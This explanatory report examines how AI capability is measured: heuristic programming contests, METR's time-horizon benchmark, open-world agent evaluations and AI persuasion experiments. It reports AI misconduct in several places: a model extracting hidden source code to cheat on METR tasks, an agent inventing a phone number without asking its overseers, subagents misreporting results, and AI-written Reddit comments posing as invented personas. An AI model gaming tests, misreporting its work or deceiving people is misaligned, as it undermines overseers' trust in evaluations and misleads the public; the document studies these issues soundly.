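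Contestants submit a program, which typically has 2 to 10 seconds to solve each input. They can generate practice inputs, watch how their program behaves and revise it as often as they like. AtCoder scores each submission on 50 to 300 hidden inputs to produce a provisional ranking. In long contests, the final ranking uses a larger set of new inputs, so a program that happens to suit the first set gains nothing. AtCoder converts each rank into a "performance" score, usually between 0 and 3500, so that results can be compared across problems.

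### The World Tour Finals of 2025 and 2026

AtCoder's best contestants meet each year at the World Tour Finals in Tokyo. In 2025, they had 10 hours for one problem and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*). On 16 July, an OpenAI model worked on the same problem as the 12 human finalists. The task was to guide robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. Contestants could add walls beforehand and assign robots to groups that moved together.

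The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, and OpenAI's model came second. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives their scores as about 1.81 trillion and 1.65 trillion points, a margin of 9.5%. Such percentages depend on the scoring formula. In the courier example, shortening the route by 8%, from 2,400 to 2,200, raises the score by only 6%.

Dębiak won partly by choosing a simple method. He thought a program to plan groups, routes and walls together would take too long to write, according to a Korean newspaper profile by 홍 (2026), *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*. Instead, he moved the robots as one group along a fixed path, improved the wall layout, and sent any stragglers to their destinations individually at the end. This method was quick to test, so he would lose little time if it proved wrong. Choosing an approach under a deadline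 is close to the tactical side of research taste, which makes these contests more relevant to judgment than an ordinary programming test.

The 2026 final lasted two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who won the contest and beat OpenAI's system, but nobody did. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the AI won by a wide margin, even though the organisers had chosen a problem designed to help humans. Dębiak guessed that the humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. The contest wasn't a rematch, since he is not among the 12 competitors listed in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists*.

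### ALE-Bench and its agent

Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, worked with AtCoder to turn 40 past contests into a benchmark called ALE-Bench. It scores a program and ranks that score against those of the original contestants. When OpenAI's o4-mini-high had four hours to improve its programs, its average performance was 1520, which would put it in the top 22% of human contestants.

o4-mini-high's AtCoder rating was much more flattering, at 2104, or the top 12%. AtCoder designed its ratings to encourage risk-taking, so a very good result raises a rating a lot and a bad one does little harm. Compared with humans who had similar ratings, o4-mini-high reached a performance of 2400 slightly more often (5.0% of problems against 4.0%) but reached 1600 much less often (32.5% against 56.2%). Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend judging AI systems by their average performance.

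Imajuku and colleagues also built ALE-Agent, a scaffold that gives a model advice on standard optimization methods and has it write many programs in parallel. The agent then tests the programs and develops the most promising ones. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten of the problems, it wrote about 1,000 programs per problem at a cost of about $100. It averaged 2285 on short contests but 1474 on long ones. They suggest that trying hundreds of programs is a large advantage over people who have time for only a few ideas, but a smaller one over people who have weeks to develop a sophisticated solution.

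With AtCoder's permission, ALE-Agent has also entered live contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that it came 21st among more than 1,000 human participants on 18 May 2025. On 14 December 2025 it came first, ahead of 804 humans, in a four-hour contest about planning production with machines that build other machines. By then it used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, calling them 4,773 times in total. Sakana AI puts the cost at about $1,300.

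The agent found the winning program in large part by trying a vast number of variations. It arrived at a clever version of *simulated annealing*, a search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because a good plan seemed to require insight from experiments. He found no such insight in the agent's logs and thought humans had still done better on that part. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, thought the solution went beyond what Nochide had expected. Sakana AI calls this proof of "original scientific discovery", which is generous for a new variation on a standard method, though the agent did more than apply a known method.

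A high score can therefore come from choosing a good approach early or from trying thousands and keeping the best. The difference matters to anyone who treats the score as a proxy for research taste, because a researcher who needs a month for each experiment can't try thousands of approaches. It may not matter to a company that only wants a better production plan.

### What contests with exact answers leave out

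Many well-known contests between AI systems and people have exact answers or a maximum score. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 (Willison, 2025). Judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked proofs out of a fixed total. In the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, which requires exact solutions, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Once several systems get perfect scores, these contests can no longer distinguish between them, but open-ended problems still can. Contestants working on open-ended problems also never know that they have finished, so they must keep choosing whether to improve their current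 program or start again.

### One problem is one draw

A ten-hour final has only one problem. If OpenAI's 2025 model had been as good as each of the 12 human finalists, it would have had a 15% chance (2/13) of finishing first or second. Its second place is therefore good evidence that it was at the finalists' level, but only weak evidence that it was better than most of them. The 2026 win is stronger evidence because of its margin, though the system might have done less well on a different problem.

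Imajuku and colleagues argue that results from long contests vary little because luck at individual steps averages out over many rounds of trial and error. That may be true within a single problem, but results also depend on how well the problem suits the contestant. ALE-Agent had placed between 8th and 53rd in contests before its win, according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026). Even after the win, the rating Sakana AI calculated for the agent would put it 66th among active users, and ratings tend to overstate AI ability.

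Entering an agent in repeated contests would give a more precise estimate of its average performance. The spread of o4-mini-high's results on ALE-Bench suggests a standard deviation of roughly 500 performance points between problems. With that much variation, a single contest would estimate an agent's average only to within about 980 points (95% interval). Entering every contest for a year would narrow this to between 230 and 310 points, depending on how many were held.

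The agent would have to stay the same all year, and its developer would have to commit in advance to publishing every result. Otherwise the developer could enter many contests and announce only its best placing. An agent with a 10% chance of winning any one contest has a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten.

### Equal time and equal cost

Humans and machines in these contests mostly get the same number of hours but can do very different amounts of work in that time. A five-minute wait between submissions allows about 120 in ten hours, but it doesn't limit how many programs a contestant can test privately. ALE-Agent can write 30 candidate programs at once and test each on 50 inputs in about 10 seconds. The ALE-Bench rules, written by ALE-Agent's developers, don't limit the computing power an agent uses to develop its programs.

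Human contestants also need rest. In 2026, AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, which removed one reason to stay up all night. A machine could still compute during those hours, so giving both sides equal time would also require pausing the machine.

Equal cost is harder to define. At an assumed $100 an hour, one expert costs $400 for a four-hour contest, so ALE-Agent's $1,300 would have paid for a team of three. A fixed spending limit would make placings easier to interpret, and results at several limits would be even better. On the ten ALE-Bench problems, a version of ALE-Agent that developed one program at a time cost $11 per problem and would have placed in the top 47% of human contestants. The version that explored many programs at once cost $100 per problem and would have placed in the top 7%. OpenAI's 2025 result is hard to compare in this way because the company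 did not reveal which model it used, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

OpenAI also sponsored both finals, which is a good reason to publish the conditions in full, though not evidence of unfair treatment. Publishing them is especially important because they differ between contests. At the ICPC, Gemini competed remotely and started 10 minutes after the human teams, and OpenAI's system could run code but had no internet access. The models at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad had no tools.

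*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a test of an AI system under stricter conditions during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system had the same limits as the students on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. The shared limits don't cover the cost of computing or how many programs a system writes before submitting one.

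### An objective that someone else supplies

Even a contest with perfectly fair rules would leave out a large part of real optimization work. AtCoder gives every contestant the scoring formula, the rules for generating inputs and a tool for viewing the results. A delivery company first has to decide how much an hour's delay matters compared with a litre of fuel, and whether its records of past journeys are accurate enough to use. Its planners may then find that drivers refuse to follow the new routes. In the delivery problem from ALE-Bench, the courier can carry any number of meals and the food tastes good even when cold, so contestants never have to consider carrying capacity or whether the food arrives warm.

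TasteVal, which also has continuous scores, withheld the scoring function on some tasks. A heuristic contest could similarly give contestants a manager's complaint and some messy records instead of a formula. Experts could then judge whether each contestant had solved a problem worth solving, but the contest would lose the objective score that made it easy to run.

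## Long projects observed from start to finish

Long projects, such as launching a product or writing a research paper, rarely come with a scoring formula. People have to work out what a good result would be, and they may not notice an early mistake for days. METR tests AI on longer tasks by adding them to an ordinary benchmark. Other researchers give an agent one real project and closely study how it goes.

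### METR's time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). At the time, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

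METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

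P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The curve averages over a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its professionals start each task with little background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project might need much less.

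Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside this range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

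The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so the trend seems more reliable than any single model's horizon. But the analysis could not rule out that METR's strongest professionals did the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the trend.

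### Running out of long tasks

Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, which are expensive because people have to do them as well. At an assumed $100 an hour, having three experts each spend a 40-hour week on the same task would cost $12,000. A suite of 100 such tasks would cost $1.2 million, and more if some experts failed, because METR's human times come from successful attempts.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least 8 hours. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The extra tasks narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, but it remained wide. The new estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, compared with 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old suite.

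Changing the tasks also changed the results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. Once a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks, the 50% point depends on a handful of the longest ones. A disputed choice about how to score those few can then change the result greatly, as happened in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

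METR (2026) caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
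|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three rules for scoring attempts in which a model cheats have problems. The model might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success rewards the model for something other than the work. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

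METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,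 and its staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks like this make the suite more relevant to research, but they bring back the problems of expert grading.

It is also unclear how well the horizon describes everyday work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter research tasks than METR's trend suggests. METR would expect some gap, since it describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

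### Five dimensions of an open-world evaluation

If long tasks are too expensive to build by the hundred, testers can run a few and learn as much as possible from each. In an *open-world evaluation*, an agent attempts a small number of long, real tasks, and people judge it mainly by closely reading the record of what it did. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish these evaluations from benchmarks along five dimensions, which the table applies to METR's January suite and to their own App Store test.

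| Dimension | METR's time-horizon suite | App Store test |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: does the agent deal with live services or users? | No, the tasks are self-contained | Yes, Apple reviewed the app |
| Complexity and duration | Mostly minutes to hours of human work | Many linked steps over ten days |
| Number of tasks | 228 | 1 |
| Human intervention | Staff fix and restart broken runs | Staff may also help with incidental obstacles |
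| Method of evaluation | Mainly automatic scores | Mainly close reading of the agent's logs |

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation is open-world. Kapoor and colleagues count Anthropic's C compiler project as open-world, even though it took place in a closed environment, because it was one long task that people assessed in detail.

The rule allowing human help is the biggest departure from benchmarking. Nobody can step in across hundreds of benchmark runs, but in a single run a person can solve a CAPTCHA so that the agent can continue. This gives a better idea of what the agent can do under favourable conditions, but it can also make the agent look more independent than it is. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask testers to record when, why and how people intervened.

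They also recommend that testers state which ability they are testing, rehearse the set-up, monitor the agent as it works, publish its logs and report the cost. Nearly all the earlier projects they reviewed neglected at least one basic requirement, such as recording interventions or releasing logs.

### An app, a compiler and a shop

The App Store agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and needed help five times. Four of those times were not the agent's fault, because Apple required a person for some steps and the scaffold crashed once. The other was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of the Apple credentials the researchers had given it. After asking for help, it found another key and carried on.

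Only $25 of the $1,000 went on development and submission. Partway through the wait for Apple's decision, and without being told to save money, the agent started passing its status checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Setting up the test also took the researchers about eight hours, but someone submitting many apps would need to do this only once.

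The logs also showed that when a form required a phone number, the agent invented one from the numbers reserved for fiction instead of asking the researchers. Apple's approval had not revealed this. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Because they discovered this only later, they suggest having a second agent watch for such behaviour during a run. Even a careful review can miss things, since the logs of a long project can contain hundreds of millions of tokens.

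Anthropic's C compiler project shows why testers need to say which ability they are testing. Agents wrote a compiler that could compile Linux. Some people saw months of expert work done in days, while others pointed out how far the result fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. The two groups were mostly judging different abilities. Kapoor and colleagues note that the project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weaker evidence that their work meets professional standards.

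In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude manage a small office shop with real customers, stock and money. Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Testers can restart the same simulated business repeatedly to compare models and see how much their results vary. They can't do either with a single real shop, because its profit may depend on who happens to work in the office.

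A simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of. Real customers can haggle, ask for products nobody expected or invent a story to get a discount, and suppliers can send the wrong goods. A model that does well in the simulation has shown that it can set prices and reorder stock over a long period, but a persuasive customer might still talk it into giving away the profits. Running a real shop is a better way to find such weaknesses, though it is a poor way to measure how common they are.

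### Agents with unpublished research questions

Research progress is harder to measure than a shop's takings, and even experts may struggle to tell whether a project is going well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

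Other developers have sent AI-written papers to conference reviewers. The advantage is that the reviewers don't know who wrote the papers, but their verdicts vary a lot. Because AI-written papers are cheap to produce, a developer can also submit many and announce only the acceptances.

Both unpublished papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a prediction model was given earlier. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing power for experiments. On a conference scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the personas paper a 2 ("reject") and the detection paper a 1 ("strong reject").

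The graders rejected both papers for similar reasons. The agents had used artificial or hand-picked data without good justification, drawn conclusions that their evidence did not support, contributed little new and written almost unreadable prose. In the detection project, for example, the agent tried a few possible warning signs inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signs would. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

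The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty cloud machines without help. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve co-authors for predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. Five times, a subagent invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught it each time.

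The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches. The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The detection agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, usually after small tests, and then spent the remaining days on a paper about why detection did not work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

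Each agent could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents needed to redesign their studies, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

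Opus 4.8 did about as well as the best experts in TasteVal, where it could usually see after each experiment whether its score had improved. It did far worse here, where it had to decide for itself what counted as progress. The two tests differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the missing score caused the failure. But it is consistent with TasteVal's finding that models did worse when the testers withheld the scoring function.

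The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. No human researcher attempted the questions under the same six-day deadline, so the study doesn't show how a person would have done. NeurIPS rejects most human submissions too, although scores of 1 and 2 are well below the level needed for acceptance. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not just report that they had made too little progress.

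Technical problems probably explain only part of the result. A bug in the scaffold forced 14 restarts in the detection project and 5 in the personas project, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to develop the best one.

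The core members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They acknowledge that this could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted the logs. They have released the reviews, as well as the logs and the agent's paper for the project whose original paper is now public, so that others can check their interpretation.

The results may already be out of date. Opus 5.5 has since scored well above Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, and the team could not test Claude Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. The study also doesn't measure how much agents help researchers who stay in charge of a project, which would take productivity trials.

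### What one success says about the success rate

The App Store test was a single trial, and the agent succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is the success rate at which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. With one trial, that rate is itself 2.5%.

For n successes in n independent trials, the lower bound is

p = 0.025^(1/n)

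An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs has a lower bound of 48% on its success rate, and ten out of ten raises the bound to 69%. Showing that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time would take 36 successes in a row, which would cost about $36,000 for the App Store test and $720,000 for the C compiler.

A few failures are just as uninformative. By the same method, two failures in two trials are compatible with a success rate as high as 84%. The two rejected papers are stronger evidence than this suggests, because the graders explained how far short the papers fell and both agents' logs contain similar mistakes. Close reading can therefore make up for some of the missing trials. It can also show whether an agent succeeded comfortably or only by luck, although readers may find the pattern they expected.

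The published app proves that an agent can publish an app with a little help, but the rejected papers do not prove that agents can't do open-ended research, because a better scaffold, a newer model or another attempt might have succeeded. Open-world evaluations are therefore most useful as an early warning. One success can alert app stores to a possible surge in AI-made submissions, even if most attempts would still fail. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before they announced it.

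Long projects are much less useful for ranking models. If two agents each succeed half the time and each makes one attempt, there is a 50% chance that one will succeed and the other will fail, even though they are equally good. Differences in human help can make the comparison even less fair. Repeating a test a year later is also a problem, because the new agent may find a description of the earlier project online.

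## Measuring persuasion when field experiments are restricted

A realistic test of persuasion would impose far more on the public than the App Store test did on Apple's reviewers, because researchers would be trying to change what people think or do without telling them. Most studies therefore use paid surveys, whose participants have agreed to take part. The effects in these surveys are large, but it is hard to tell how much would remain in ordinary life.

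### Four outcomes that can come apart

Studies use the word "persuasion" for at least four different outcomes: a high rating for convincing text, a shift in stated attitude, a lasting shift, and a change in behaviour. Suppose a chatbot argues that a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. A resident might rate the argument as convincing without changing their mind. They might say in a survey that they support the charge more than before, but return to their old opinion within a month. Or they might keep the new opinion but never sign a petition or otherwise act on it. Success in bargaining is a separate outcome, because a negotiator can also offer better terms.

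Most of the evidence is about stated attitudes. In the standard experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to a conversation with a persuader and the rest to a control group, and everyone rates the statement again. The effect is

effect = mean final rating (treatment) − mean final rating (control)

If the treatment group finishes at 58 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 percentage points. The control group matters because people may give a different answer the second time even if nobody tried to persuade them. Researchers also usually adjust for each person's first rating, which removes much of the random variation.

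A 9-point effect may mean that everyone moved a little, and someone who goes from 10 to 19 still opposes the statement, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns, but their conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

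A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted attitudes by 11.8 points, while one from August 2024 shifted them by 8.6. The researchers believe the two models are the same size, which suggests that the difference comes from later training. They estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds 1.6 points. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

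The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. Across all the experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

This doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. Telling one model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was too weak to settle the question.

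Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

### Three national elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion during election campaigns. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.

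The experiments included more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health-news site. It reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Opinions also shifted in the Canadian and Polish experiments, and about a third of the American effect remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

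These are shifts in stated preference, and most people who move four points on a 100-point scale will still vote the same way. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign. According to a commentary it quotes, the models spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful. A campaign could therefore mislead voters with such a system without intending to.

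### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

An effect of 10 points is hard to interpret without a human baseline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes several such baselines. Its first three experiments covered ten UK policy issues, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

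| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid preparation and a say in which issues to argue. The best-performing debater won £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI's was still 4.1 points larger.

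Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI's advantage in text therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver. The result may not carry over to phone calls or doorstep conversations, because nobody could follow an AI that talked five times as fast as a person.

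Participants' suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the persuasion score is a poor measure of whether a system informs or misleads people.

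In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is clear.

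A donation is real behaviour, although giving away part of an unexpected £1 is much easier than giving away £50 of one's wages. The donation test also matters because changing people's attitudes doesn't necessarily change their actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. They therefore told Claude to concentrate on what each donation would achieve.

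Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same issues again, usually about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, when participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

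The remaining 1.9 points are some evidence that participants hadn't just said what the researchers seemed to want to hear. Before this, the longest follow-up of AI conversations was two months, in a 2024 paper on conspiracy beliefs. The journal Science has since flagged that paper because of problems in its analysis. Its authors say a corrected analysis gives similar results, and the journal is evaluating them, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

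### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A team linked to the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificiality of surveys by testing AI on people who had not agreed to take part. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post opinions for others to challenge. The poster awards a "delta" to any comment that leads them to reconsider or modify their view.

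*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft paper, describes how AI-written comments appeared on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The system randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. "Generic" replies used only the post itself. "Personalised" replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. "Community-aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies for each post, and an AI judge picked the best. A researcher checked each comment before it was posted, but readers were not told that an AI had written it.

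The team had 478 observations after excluding posts that users had since deleted. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. According to the draft, the personalised comments performed in the 99th percentile of users.

The comparison with humans is weaker than these figures make it seem. The team randomised which kind of AI reply a post received, but not whether a comment came from an AI or a person. It also skipped posts that required recent knowledge and lost over half of its sample to deletion. Some of the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Part of the measured effect may therefore come from invented experience,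 which an honest human commenter could not use. Random assignment does allow a fair comparison of personalised and generic replies, which did about equally well. This fits the small effect of personalisation in the 2025 survey experiments.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had happened. They told members on 26 April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to Search Engine Journal, they objected to the deception and said that, after the ethics commission had reviewed "values based arguments", the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The team also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

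The researchers replied that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators said the university had formally warned the principal investigator but considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Their draft went offline, though Retraction Watch kept a copy.

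Responsibility for the experiment remained unclear. According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university says the committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but could not enforce this advice. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also says the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

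### Why a live election is off limits

Several rules of research ethics at issue in the Zurich case also apply to elections. *Consent* means that people agree to take part after learning what could happen to them. Limited *deception* can be acceptable, because people may behave differently if they know exactly what a study is testing. Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments, for example, had agreed to join a study but did not know whether their partner was human. *Debriefing* means telling participants afterwards what the researchers hid and correcting any false beliefs the study created.

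Researchers also have to consider third parties, who are affected by an experiment without taking part in it. On r/ChangeMyView, these included everyone who now wonders whether they are arguing with a bot. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* quotes a statement in which the moderators argued that such experiments affect "communities, not just individuals".

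A covert AI trial on voters would break all of these rules. The voters would not have consented. Researchers could not tell them the truth before the vote without spoiling the measurement, and a debriefing afterwards would come too late to change their votes. Even if every participant agreed, the experiment might change who governs the rest of the electorate. Like a hazardous laboratory trial, it could cause the harm that makes the ability worth measuring.

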